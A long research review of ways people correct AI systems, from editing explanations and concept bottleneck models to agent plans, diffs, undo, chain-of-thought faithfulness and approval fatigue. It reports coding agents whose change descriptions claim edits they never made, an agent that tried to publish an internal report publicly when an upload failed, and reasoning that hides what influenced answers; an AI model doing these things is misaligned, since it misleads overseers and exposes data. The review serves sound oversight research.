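Ross and colleagues tested this kind of correction on images of handwritten digits. They put a small grey square in a corner of each image. Its shade matched the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network learned to rely on the squares, so it classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. Penalising sensitivity to the squares raised test accuracy to about 96%, which is what the same network reached on ordinary digits. In a simpler test with coloured patterns,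 marking 50 examples, or 0.2% of the data, was enough to make the network switch to a different rule.

### Testing corrections on real images

Friedrich and colleagues compared six methods, including this one, which they call RRR. RRR raised accuracy from 78.9% to 98.8% on their version of the altered digits and from 58.3% to 89.4% on pictures of clothing with similar squares. On real photos of skin lesions, where the misleading features were not artificial, none of the six methods improved accuracy. The uncorrected model scored 88.4% and the RRR model 88.1%.

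Heatmaps of the corrected skin-lesion model showed less attention to the misleading areas, but they also showed that the model was using another irrelevant feature, the dark corners of the photos. Penalising one shortcut doesn't ensure that the model will use the right evidence instead.

The researchers also gave the methods arbitrary markings instead of correct ones. One method, CDEP, improved accuracy on the digits by 17.8 percentage points with arbitrary markings and 18.2 with correct ones, so its improvement depended little on what the user marked. Another, RBR, gained 20.2 points with correct markings but lost 22.1 with arbitrary ones. RRR was more dependable, gaining 19.9 points with correct markings, 19.6 with incomplete ones and only 3.3 with arbitrary ones.

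Friedrich and colleagues took the correct markings from the known positions of the squares, so their experiments don't show whether people can supply good ones. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues tested this with 713 people in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025). Participants saw blurred photos with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. Their corrections were generally good, and it made little difference whether they saw most of the errors early or late. But the classifier was fictitious, so no model learned from the corrections. Finding a face is also much easier than deciding which parts of a skin lesion matter.

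### Correcting a concept

Users may find it easier to correct a model that reasons with concepts they already use. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) describes models that predict in two stages, ŷ = f(g(x)). For a knee X-ray *x*, the first stage, *g*, estimates ten things that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. The second stage, *f*, uses only those estimates to predict the severity of arthritis. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can change that estimate and immediately get a new prediction.

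This design need not make a model less accurate. On the X-rays, the best concept models had a typical error of 0.418 on the severity scale, compared with 0.441 for a standard model. But on photos of 200 bird species, the best concept model was wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the standard one. The developer also needs training data already labelled with the concepts, which for the birds included 112 attributes such as wing colour.

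Correcting two concepts reduced the error on X-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in one model whose two stages were trained together, supplying the true concepts slightly increased the error. Joint training can change the meaning of a model's concepts to improve its predictions, so its "bone spur" label may no longer exactly match what a radiologist means by the term.

Changing a concept normally fixes only the current prediction. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) adds a memory of past corrections, which the model reuses when a similar case arrives. In earlier models, a user who corrected a bird's wing colour might also have to correct related attributes one by one. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) introduces a model that updates these automatically.

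Researchers continue to report that correcting a model's explanation improves its accuracy. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), accuracy rose steadily as more groups of concepts were corrected. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a system that classifies an image from a written caption, so a user can correct the system by editing the caption. Adding one concept to each caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on the classes the model most often got wrong, for example from 60.6% to 72.8% on flowers.

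These gains may be smaller in practice, because the corrections came from existing labels rather than from users. In the caption experiment, the program chose each added concept from a list for the correct class. A user who already knows the correct class can enter it instead of correcting concepts. Correcting concepts is most useful when a person can judge the concept but not the final answer, as when a beginner can see that a bird has a white belly but can't name the species. The retailer's clerk already knows which queue an email belongs in, so would gain little.

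Strong corrections can also break predictions that were right. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested corrections on large sets of general photos and bird photos by raising the scores of concepts known to be present. A mild increase gave the best balance between fixing errors and preserving correct answers.

### Rewriting the model's rules

*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes CoExplain, a program that lets people rewrite a whole set of rules. It presents a neural network as a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions such as whether a house's living area is above a certain size. The user can add, remove or change questions, and the program converts the edited tree into a network with the same structure. It can then suggest improvements based on training data, either by adjusting only the thresholds or by reorganising the tree. Sliders control how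 far the suggestions may depart from the user's version.

The researchers tested CoExplain with 43 people from a university on predicting income, house prices and heart disease. They trained the model on one part of each dataset and gave participants a guideline rule derived from a different part, so that the participants and the model would disagree. Fifteen people could only read the model's rules, 14 could edit them by hand and 14 could edit them with the program's suggestions.

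| | Read only | Edited by hand | Edited with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the model's original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| How often participants predicted the heart-disease model's answer without seeing its rules | 60.5% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| Average number of edits | None | 14.05 | 9.00 |
| Average editing time | None | 7.18 min | 3.36 min |

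Editing by hand lowered accuracy on the original data by 19 percentage points, and the program's suggestions recovered about half of that. If a company's customers are the same as before, the edits have made the model worse, but if the customers have changed and staff know in what way, accuracy on old data is a poor guide to how well the edited model will work.

The gains on the guideline data are uncertain. The overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the effect varied by task. Participants had also received a rule derived from that data, so some of the improvement may come from copying the rule. People who edited the rules were better at predicting the model's answers, partly because they were predicting the results of their own rules. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it."

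The 14 people who edited by hand thought aloud as they worked, and most preferred rules that made sense to them over the more accurate guideline rules. One participant said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic." Many also found it hard to choose thresholds, such as the blood pressure at which heart disease becomes likely. A product could therefore let users decide which factors matter, then set the thresholds itself using data. When CoExplain suggested changes, participants accepted about 90% of them.

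Chen and colleagues also compared editing with labelling. On the heart-disease task, a model needed 148 labelled cases to match the results of editing with AI help. Labelling them at 6.6 seconds each would take about 16 minutes, nearly five times as long as the editing. The labels came from the guideline rule, not from people.

EluciDebug's users got better results from labelling when the model could use every word, but people in the two experiments had to convey different kinds of knowledge. Chen and colleagues gave people a rule, which they could write down directly but could convey through labels only one case at a time. Many people can recognise an email about hockey without being able to list all the words that identify it. A company should probably edit rules if it has a written refund policy, and collect examples if it relies on its clerks' judgement.

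### When edits go wrong

Correcting a model by editing its explanation depends on the explanation being faithful to the model. EluciDebug's explanation is faithful because it displays the numbers the classifier uses. CoExplain's trees only approximate the network, though they agreed with it on about 97% of cases. At that rate, the tree and the sorter would disagree on about 300 of the retailer's 10,000 monthly emails. In the study, small differences in agreement had no clear effect on the quality of people's edits.

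Explanations of image models can be much less reliable. Friedrich and colleagues applied three explanation methods to the same models and sometimes got opposite results. After they trained the digit model with RRR, the method used in training showed no attention to the grey squares, while another, LIME, still gave them a score of 32.1%, down from 59.8%. A company that checks a correction with the same method it used to make it may therefore think a shortcut has disappeared when it hasn't.

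The method that Ross and colleagues used can also miss important features. When a model is very confident, a small change to any one feature may barely affect the answer, so even a feature the model depends on can appear unimportant. Explanations are particularly unreliable early in training. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* recommends hiding them until the model has learned from some examples.

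*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, a 2021 survey of 15 studies by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, reports that people tend to correct the few features that surprise them most and ignore the rest. People without technical training are also poor at adjusting numerical weights. Edits that each fix one prediction can together reduce overall accuracy, and feedback brings only small improvements when a model is already fairly good. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest combining several people's feedback and letting them check it before it changes the model.

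### Why large language models are harder to edit

Most of these experiments used small models. Chen and colleagues limited their networks to about 150 neurons and used tasks with only four or five facts about each case. Of the 15 studies in the 2021 survey, 13 sorted texts into categories, and only two used pre-trained language models, which were tiny by today's standards. Four of the 15 simulated the people giving feedback. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had not seen the approach widely used in real applications.

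A large language model has no short list of words to edit. When it drafts a reply to a customer, it predicts each word fragment in turn, and each prediction depends on its instructions, the customer's email and the draft so far. A 200-word reply would need more than 200 heatmaps, one for each fragment. If the clerk asks the model to explain its reply and then edits the explanation, the edit doesn't change the model's weights. It may improve the next draft if it stays in the conversation, but only as an ordinary instruction would.

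A more practical option is to have the language model write rules or a program that people can inspect and change. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) reports a test in which 20 people taught a system group activities by demonstrating and describing them. The system produced a program and explained it with its own narrated demonstrations, which users could correct in the same way. Corrections made the programs 16.68% more complete on average, although results varied widely and most people had time for only one round. Eighteen of the 20 found the system easy to correct.

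The retailer could similarly ask a language model to write 20 sorting rules, have a supervisor edit them, and let ordinary software apply them. The supervisor could then see exactly what each edit did. But fixed rules would handle unusual emails less well than the language model would.

### Adjusting internal features

Researchers can also edit a model through its internal features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable ideas. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe an early version in which people looked at word clouds showing what each feature of a small text classifier responded to, then switched off irrelevant features. The researchers then retrained the model. This worked better for obvious faults, such as gender bias in detecting abusive language, than for subtle ones.

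The same idea applies to large language models. In May 2024, Anthropic briefly offered the public a version of Claude in which it had strengthened a feature representing the Golden Gate Bridge, and the chatbot brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. That December, the company Goodfire released Ember, a service that let software developers find and adjust features in Meta's Llama models. Ember made the method available commercially, but to developers rather than office workers.

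Editing a model's internal features did not beat simpler methods in an early comparison. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of making two small Google Gemma models include a chosen concept in their answers. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding internal features, were not competitive with either. Newer methods or larger models might give different results.

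Adjusting features also requires access to the model's internal computations, which most business customers don't have. A retailer that wants its assistant to stop offering refunds can instead add that rule to the assistant's standing instructions.

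## Showing plans, sources and changes in generative AI products

Writing assistants, coding tools and agents let users approve a plan, check sources, review a marked-up list of changes, and undo them. These features let people who can't edit the language model inspect what the product is about to do or has just done, but they don't show why the model produced an output.

| | Errors it exposes | What the user can do | Errors it misses |
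|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | A misunderstood request, a wrong target, a missing step | Edit or reject it before anything happens | Mistakes in carrying out a good plan |
| Sources | Invented or misread facts | Open the source and fix the claim | A source that is out of date, or one the product never found |
| List of changes | Edits nobody asked for, bad wording | Accept or reject each change | Anything that should have changed but didn't |
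| Undo | None by itself | Restore the earlier version | Errors nobody notices, and effects outside the file |

Suppose the retailer asks an agent to shorten the refund period from 30 days to 14 throughout its help pages. The plan lists eight pages, and a supervisor strikes out one about warranties. A link to the new policy confirms the 14-day period. The list of changes shows that the agent also rewrote a paragraph about delivery, which the supervisor rejects. But if the agent missed a ninth page that mentions the refund period, that page will not appear in the plan, the sources or the changes. The supervisor would have to search the site for "30 days" to find it.

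### ECHO, a slide editor that shows its plan first

In *ECHO*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a research prototype for editing presentation slides, not a commercial product. Before designing it, they interviewed ten people who often make presentations, five students and five professionals in fields such as consulting and marketing. All ten had recently used AI tools and described growing frustration as prompt after prompt failed to produce the layout they wanted. One gave up after the sixth prompt because the tool kept redoing the whole slide, including the parts they liked. Four feared that an AI edit would irreversibly damage a finished presentation.

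A management consultant compared the AI to an intern who comes back with a completely different slide and can't be asked, "what were you thinking?" Fu and colleagues report that the interviewees wanted to preview the AI's planned actions and step in before it carried them out. They did not ask for full interpretability, although the consultant's comparison sounds like a request for an explanation of the model. This finding supports the preference for correction more directly than most of the interviews in earlier sections do, but it comes from ten people. The interviewers had also shown them sketches of four designs, including a plan preview, which may have suggested the answer.

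ECHO handles a request in five steps:

1. It converts the presentation file into a list of the elements on each slide, with their positions and identifiers.
2. The user types an instruction and can click on the element it refers to.
3. A language model writes a plan, which consists of a short explanation and a list of operations from a fixed set, such as moving a box or changing a colour.
4. The user confirms or rejects the plan.
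5. Ordinary software saves a snapshot of the file and carries out the operations.

The list of operations reliably shows what will happen, because the software carries out that same list. But the model could list one change and describe a different one in the explanation beside it.

The confirmation step matters because the model often gets the plan wrong. On 20 editing instructions, ECHO identified the right element 85% of the time with GPT-5 and 55% with the weakest of the four models tested. The same models scored 0% without ECHO, but they had little chance of naming the right element because they had not received the list of slide elements. In a larger test, where ECHO could also use a model that took an image of the slide as input, ECHO found the right element every time but scored only 10.1% for choosing the right operation. A user who checks only the selected element could approve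 the wrong change to it.

Fu and colleagues then asked 14 people, ten of them students, to make the same five-slide academic presentation twice, once with ECHO and once with PowerPoint and ChatGPT in separate windows. The order varied between participants. On a standard questionnaire that scores workload out of 100, the average was 65.4 with ECHO and 82.6 with PowerPoint and ChatGPT. The task took an average of 13.2 minutes with ECHO and 17.8 minutes with the other tools. Participants confirmed 81.3% of ECHO's plans and used undo 1.7 times per task.

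The exact workload scores are doubtful because the averages reported for the questionnaire's six parts imply overall scores of about 73 and 59, although the relative drop is similar. The study can't show how much the plan contributed, because ECHO also let people click on elements, apply templates and reuse saved preferences, all without switching windows. The researchers didn't measure the quality of the finished slides.

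### Plans in commercial agents

Some commercial agents show users their plans and let them intervene. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can present a plan for approval before it changes any files. Manus, a general-purpose agent, outlines its steps, keeps a detailed log and lets the user take over the computer it is using.

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use Manus and OpenAI's Operator, which has since become part of ChatGPT's agent. Most often used chatbots, but none had used an agent. Each participant attempted two of three tasks: planning a holiday, making slides, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. They generally succeeded, though the researchers had chosen tasks they knew to be simple and doable.

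Fourteen of the 31 users ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking Operator as a suspected bot. Operator often froze without an error message, and some users blamed themselves or their computers. One said, "I didn't realize it was failing." Users needed to know that the agent was stuck and what they could do about it. Approving a plan at the start would not have helped with these errors.

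Manus showed far more of its work, but users had trouble finding the important steps in its long, uniform logs. Small corrections were also difficult. One participant felt that removing a block of text from one slide took longer than creating the other seven, and several thought it would be quicker to start again than to ask for changes. Others wanted a button to pause or stop the agent. Shome and colleagues recommend letting users review plans, pause the agent, compare versions visually and undo selected changes, but they did not test these features.

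People can also approve a bad plan or spoil a good one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent that carried out six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making payments. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could intervene while it worked, some could do both and the rest could do neither.

Three of the six plans were flawed. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, only 3% to 21% correctly judged whether to trust a flawed plan, depending on the task and group. Editing helped with one plan that combined two actions in a single step, which made the agent miss a payment. Nobody got a correct result with the original plan, but 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. But editing lowered the average quality of the three perfect plans from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

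Even with one of the perfect plans, the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. About 6% of people got the right booking when everything was automatic, compared with 23% when they could intervene while the agent worked. The language model behind this agent was much weaker than current ones, so these success rates are out of date. However, a better model may also write more convincing plans, and its remaining errors could be harder to spot.

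### Checking sources and changes

A source is useful when the user can open it and compare it with the output. One participant in the study by Shome and colleagues noticed that Manus had recommended courses that didn't exist, even though it had searched the web. A link to each course would have exposed the problem immediately. But a list of links can be tedious to check. Some participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which tested several ways to display an agent's work, had trouble navigating a view based on citations.

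The same study suggests that people should check the result before the process. When the agent's result was wrong, participants noticed 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% of the time with a view that focused on the outcome. Many accepted wrong results because the steps looked reasonable. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, which the researchers did not balance between the displays.

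In coding tools, a "diff" shows the user every line that the agent added or removed. Ordinary software calculates it by comparing the old and new files, so it doesn't depend on the model's own description, which can be wrong. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 sets of code changes that five agents had submitted to public projects. They found that 1.7% had descriptions that badly mismatched the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

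Gong and colleagues also classified 432 partial or complete mismatches by hand. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes the agent had not made, and in 22.0% it left out significant changes. A reviewer could spot either fault by reading the diff. The overall mismatch rate is uncertain because it comes from an automatic score that missed about 45% of the clear mismatches in a hand-checked sample.

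*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions generally matched their edits. According to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), agents describe individual changes well but are worse than people at summarising a whole set of changes. A reviewer who reads only the summary therefore relies on the agent's weaker form of description.

A diff shows what changed in the code, but someone has to run the program to find out whether it works. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a shift in software engineering from supervising each step towards checking evidence that the agent supplies, such as passing tests, screenshots and instructions for reproducing a problem. The tests should include some that the agent didn't write, because an agent that misunderstood the request may repeat the mistake in its own tests.

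### What undo can reverse

Undo is the only one of these tools that works without anyone understanding the error, though someone must still notice it and a complete copy of the earlier version must exist. ECHO applied large batches of changes to 11 real presentations, then restored every file exactly. Exact restoration matters because three of the ten people interviewed had seen an AI edit damage an embedded chart, diagram or animation, which they then had to rebuild.

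Version control stores successive versions of programmers' files, but it can restore only work that someone has saved to it. An agent can delete unsaved work with a single command. Claude Code now checks for unsaved changes before it allows a command that could discard them.

Restoring a saved copy of a file cannot reverse an action outside that file, such as a payment or a sent email. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident in which Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt. If the report had been published, deleting it would not have removed any copies that people had already made. An agent therefore needs permission before an irreversible action, even if the user can undo everything else it does.

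### Why the model's stated reasoning is a weaker guide

Many products also show the steps the model writes out before it answers, called its chain of thought, or a summary of those steps. Like any explanation, these can leave out something that influenced the answer, which can lead the user to correct the wrong thing. For example, an assistant might cite the returns policy when it offers a customer a refund, but actually offer it because of an old note calling the customer "important". Rewording the policy then might not change the next such refund.

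*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models for this kind of omission. Its 5,000 prompts contained information about the user's preferences, such as whether the user was politically liberal or conservative. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The information about the user was worded identically whether it appeared in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of emails, Slack messages or notes.

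The researchers selected the answers that followed the user's preference and checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to do so. They included only cases where the model had taken no firm position without the information. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

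This is a serious problem for office assistants, which get much of their information by looking up emails and documents. The experiment has limits, though. Another AI model judged the answers and the reasoning, and a second judge agreed with it often but not always. All 15 models have publicly available weights, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial ones.

A model's visible answer may omit even more than its chain of thought. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted hints in multiple-choice questions for 12 models. Keyword matching detected acknowledgments of the hints in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the visible answers.

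*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs the steps to reach the answer. A user may therefore learn more from the steps of a long calculation than from the stated reasons for recommending a supplier. But even for logic problems, a correct answer can come with the wrong reasons. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), models had to recognise when a missing fact made a statement impossible to prove. Of 91 correct answers of this kind, only 11% included reasoning that identified the missing fact.

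### Checks that don't rely on the model's account

A user can look for the cause of an error by opening a source, adding up a column of figures or running a program. The user can also change one part of the request and see whether the error disappears.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that automatically changes a model's input and checks whether its answer changes. In one case, Google's Gemma model was explaining a short program that contained a function for choosing random numbers. The model said that the function returned values from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model got the range wrong in only 1 of 30. A programmer who knows this can avoid the error by renaming the inputs, without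 understanding the model's internals or asking it to explain its answer.

Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools that read a model's internal activity. None of the tools made the agent better at predicting which prompt edits would change the model's behaviour than it was with the conversation alone. A person with access to the model can more simply make the edit and look at the result.

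One attempt isn't enough to show that a user's change fixed an error, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. If an error occurs half the time, it has a 50% chance of not appearing on the next attempt even if the change had no effect. The chance of it not appearing in five attempts by luck is about 3%. Few office workers will repeat a request five times to fix one email, but it may be worth it for an instruction that a company uses every day.

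### Approval fatigue

Asking people to approve every action gives them many chances to correct an agent, but they may stop reading the requests. Claude Code originally asked for approval before every command and file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic later found that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless.

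In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most programmers do.

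Claude Code's "auto mode" uses another model to check each action and block risky ones. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the commands it had allowed, so combining the two would have blocked 943. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. The company has a commercial interest in letting its agent work without interruption.

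Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its requests to approve single actions. They may read plans more carefully or disagree with more of them. A plan gives them one decision about the whole task rather than dozens about individual commands. OpenAI's Codex has a similar option, in which a separate agent reviews actions that would otherwise need a person's approval.

Some users already decide when to supervise. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approved fewer steps but interrupted the agent more often. One engineer featured in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to approving each step when the work affects other teams. The retailer could similarly let its agent draft and revise help pages freely but require approval before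 it publishes a page or sends a customer a refund.

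## How explanations and feedback controls affect trust and use

EluciDebug, the prototype email sorter whose users could edit its word list, combined explanations with a way to make corrections, so the experiment couldn't show how each affected people's opinion of the sorter. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) tested each separately in two experiments, also using emails about hockey and baseball.

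### Separating explanations from feedback

Smith-Renner and colleagues recruited 180 people for each experiment and asked them to imagine sorting their boss's inbox with a model's help. In the first experiment, the model was trained on only 16 emails and was right 76.5% of the time. In the second, it was trained on 200 and was right 94.4% of the time. Participants reviewed 20 emails with the model's predictions, of which five were wrong in the first experiment and two in the second.

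Half the participants saw an explanation, which highlighted the three words that most influenced each prediction. The researchers also divided participants by the feedback they could give. Some gave none, some confirmed or corrected each prediction (instance-level feedback), and some named three words the model should use (feature-level feedback). The researchers said the model would learn from this feedback after the 20th email, but they never updated it during the experiment. The results therefore reflect the experience of giving feedback without any improvement in the model's predictions.

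The table shows how many people agreed that using the model would frustrate them and how many agreed that they would trust it. Each row covers about 30 people per experiment.

| | Weak model: frustrated | Weak model: trusted it | Strong model: frustrated | Strong model: trusted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation, no feedback | 50% | 57% | 7% | 90% |
| No explanation, instance-level feedback | 27% | 73% | 20% | 70% |
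| No explanation, feature-level feedback | 23% | 77% | 20% | 63% |
| Explanation, no feedback | 73% | 30% | 23% | 73% |
| Explanation, instance-level feedback | 62% | 38% | 27% | 77% |
| Explanation, feature-level feedback | 48% | 45% | 10% | 83% |

With the weak model, explanations significantly increased frustration and reduced trust, while both kinds of feedback had the opposite effects. People who saw explanations but couldn't give feedback had the worst experience.

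In a study by Smith-Renner and colleagues, explanations raised the share of frustrated people by 23 percentage points among those who couldn't give feedback and by 25 to 35 points among those who could. This only partly supports the team's prediction that explanations would frustrate people by revealing flaws they couldn't fix. Participants complained mostly about the model's quality, which the explanations made more obvious. One wrote, "I don't think it highlighted the best words in many cases."

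With the strong model, few people were frustrated, and neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected their frustration. Trust depended on the combination of the two. Only 63% of those who had to name words without seeing an explanation trusted the model, compared with 90% of those who had neither explanations nor feedback. Trust was higher, at 83%, among people who named words and also saw explanations, but the researchers did not report that difference as significant. Smith-Renner and colleagues concluded that designers shouldn't ask for detailed feedback without giving an explanation.

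After the experiments, the researchers applied each person's feedback to the model. Feature-level feedback raised the weak model's accuracy by 9.7 points on average and instance-level feedback by 7.1. The strong model gained only 1.4 and 0.7 points. Seeing explanations changed these gains by less than 0.2 points, so explanations did not help people make better corrections. But the participants could already tell hockey from baseball, and explanations might help more when people know less about the subject.

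Many people expected the model to improve even when they had given it no feedback. Of the 60 people in the weak-model experiment who gave none, 47% thought it would do better on new emails. When the researchers showed them an email the model had misfiled, 53% thought it would now get that email right. Only 13% explained that the model had nothing to learn from. One participant believed that "these programs get better as they function". A company that offers no way to give feedback may therefore still disappoint users who assume the product is learning from them.

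### Fixing errors can make them more noticeable

Compared with giving no feedback, naming words made people trust the weak model more but rate its accuracy lower, which seems contradictory. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) found that giving feedback could lower both trust and perceived accuracy.

Researchers asked 153 people to review 90 photos in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves and made deliberate errors in 18 photos. Everyone judged whether the boxes in each photo were correct. One group also fixed the errors by deleting and drawing boxes, and believed the system would learn from this between rounds. Depending on the version people saw, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90%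 to 70%.

Honeycutt and colleagues found that people who fixed the system's errors trusted it less and gave lower estimates of its accuracy, whether or not it had improved. The researchers had expected people to trust the system more if it improved after their corrections. The effects were small, with the difference between the groups accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust and 3.5% in accuracy estimates. The researchers suggest that people remembered the errors better because fixing a photo took more effort than approving one.

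The two groups differed both in the work they did and in what they believed, because only the group that fixed errors thought the system was learning. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) tested these two factors separately in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, then repeated the experiment with text. In the table, η² is the share of the variation associated with the kind of feedback people gave. A p-value below 0.05 is usually considered significant.

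| Experiment | People | What some participants corrected | Effect on trust | Effect on estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 153 | Boxes around faces | Lower (η² = 0.049) | Lower (η² = 0.035) |
| 2026, first | 107 | Boxes around faces | Not significant | Not significant (p = 0.050) |
| 2026, second | 144 | Topics and lists of relevant words | Not significant (p = 0.43) | Not significant (p = 0.39) |
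| 2026, third | 94 | Topics and lists of relevant words | Not significant (p = 0.23) | Not significant (p = 0.42) |

In the first of the 2026 experiments, believing that the system was learning made no significant difference. People who fixed boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse over time (η² = 0.037), although its accuracy stayed at 80%. Honeycutt and colleagues write in their abstract that correcting objective errors lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but only the 2020 experiment showed that clearly. The later experiment also reused data from 2020 for two of its four groups, so it isn't an independent test.

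In the two text experiments, a model sorted passages from history and computer-science textbooks by topic and listed the five words that had most influenced each choice. One group of participants only reviewed the results, a second corrected the topic and rated the words' relevance, and a third also rewrote the list of words. These differences did not significantly affect participants' trust in the model or their estimates of its accuracy. Participants in every group thought the model improved over the three rounds, though its accuracy never changed.

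Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference between the photo and text experiments comes from how subjective the tasks were. A face is either in a box or not, but people can reasonably disagree about which five words matter most. Choosing the words may feel more like teaching the model how one thinks than like correcting its mistakes.

This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers acknowledge they didn't vary subjectivity directly. Unlike the photo experiments, the text experiments also gave everyone explanations. And the people who corrected topics didn't trust the model significantly less, even though they were correcting objective errors, since every passage clearly came from one subject or the other. The effort of redrawing boxes could explain the results equally well. If so, the retailer should worry more about the two minutes a clerk spends moving a misfiled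 email than about whether the misfiling is an objective error.

### Willingness to use an adjustable algorithm

People who are free to ignore an algorithm use it more when they can change its answers. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test, on a scale of 0 to 100. Participants could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model that was off by an average of 17.5 points, and they earned a larger bonus for more accurate predictions.

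In the first study, with 288 people, only 32% chose to use the model when they couldn't change its predictions. The share was 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points, and 73% when they could change any 10 of the 20 predictions freely. People who could change the predictions made smaller errors and earned more because more of them used the model.

A second study, with 816 people, tested how much control people needed to be willing to use the model. When they couldn't change its predictions, 47% chose to use it. That rose to 71% when they could adjust the predictions by up to 10 points or up to 5, and to 68% when the limit was 2. Most people didn't use all the control they had, and those with a 2-point limit moved the predictions by 1.33 points on average.

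In a third study, 818 people made ten predictions with the model and then chose a method for ten more. People who could adjust the model in the first round were more satisfied, and 30% of them then chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who could not adjust it. This comparison may exaggerate the benefit of control, because the people who could not adjust the model had made none of the first ten predictions themselves and so had no evidence of how poor their own predictions would be.

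In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021) replicated the main result with 157 students in Germany who forecast a share price averaging €100. In the group that couldn't change the algorithm, 44% chose to use it, compared with 69% in the group that could adjust its forecasts by up to €5. A third group could set how much weight the algorithm gave to market sentiment but couldn't adjust its forecasts, and 58% of them chose to use it, which was not significantly more than 44%.

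People may therefore care more about deciding the final answer than about influencing how the algorithm reaches it. The experiment is too small to settle this, and the researchers had told participants that sentiment had only a medium effect on the price. The preference for control isn't specific to algorithms. In a further study, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some people another person's predictions instead of an algorithm's. The share who accepted them rose from 21% to 41% when people could adjust the predictions slightly.

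### Feeling in control and getting better results

The adjustments themselves barely changed accuracy. In the German experiment, the algorithm's forecasts were off by €13.40 on average when nobody could change them and by €13.52 after people had adjusted them. People who relied on their own forecasts were off by €18.28. Results improved overall because more people used the algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts.

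A company can estimate how much harm from users' adjustments it could accept in return for greater use. Each person who switched to the algorithm reduced their error by about €4.88. The share of participants who used it was 25 percentage points higher, so the average benefit across the whole group was about €1.22. Users made up 69% of the group, so their adjustments could have made the algorithm's forecasts up to €1.76 worse (1.22 / 0.69) before cancelling the benefit. The adjustments actually made the forecasts €0.12 worse.

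Letting people change a model's output freely is riskier than limiting their changes. In the second round of the third study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who could adjust the output by up to 10 points had an average error of 17.9, about the same as the 18.2 of those who left it unchanged. People who could change it freely had an average error of 20.3. In the first round, people with limited control were just as satisfied as those with unlimited control. But a limit would be a mistake when people have important information that the model lacks, as a doctor who has examined the patient might.

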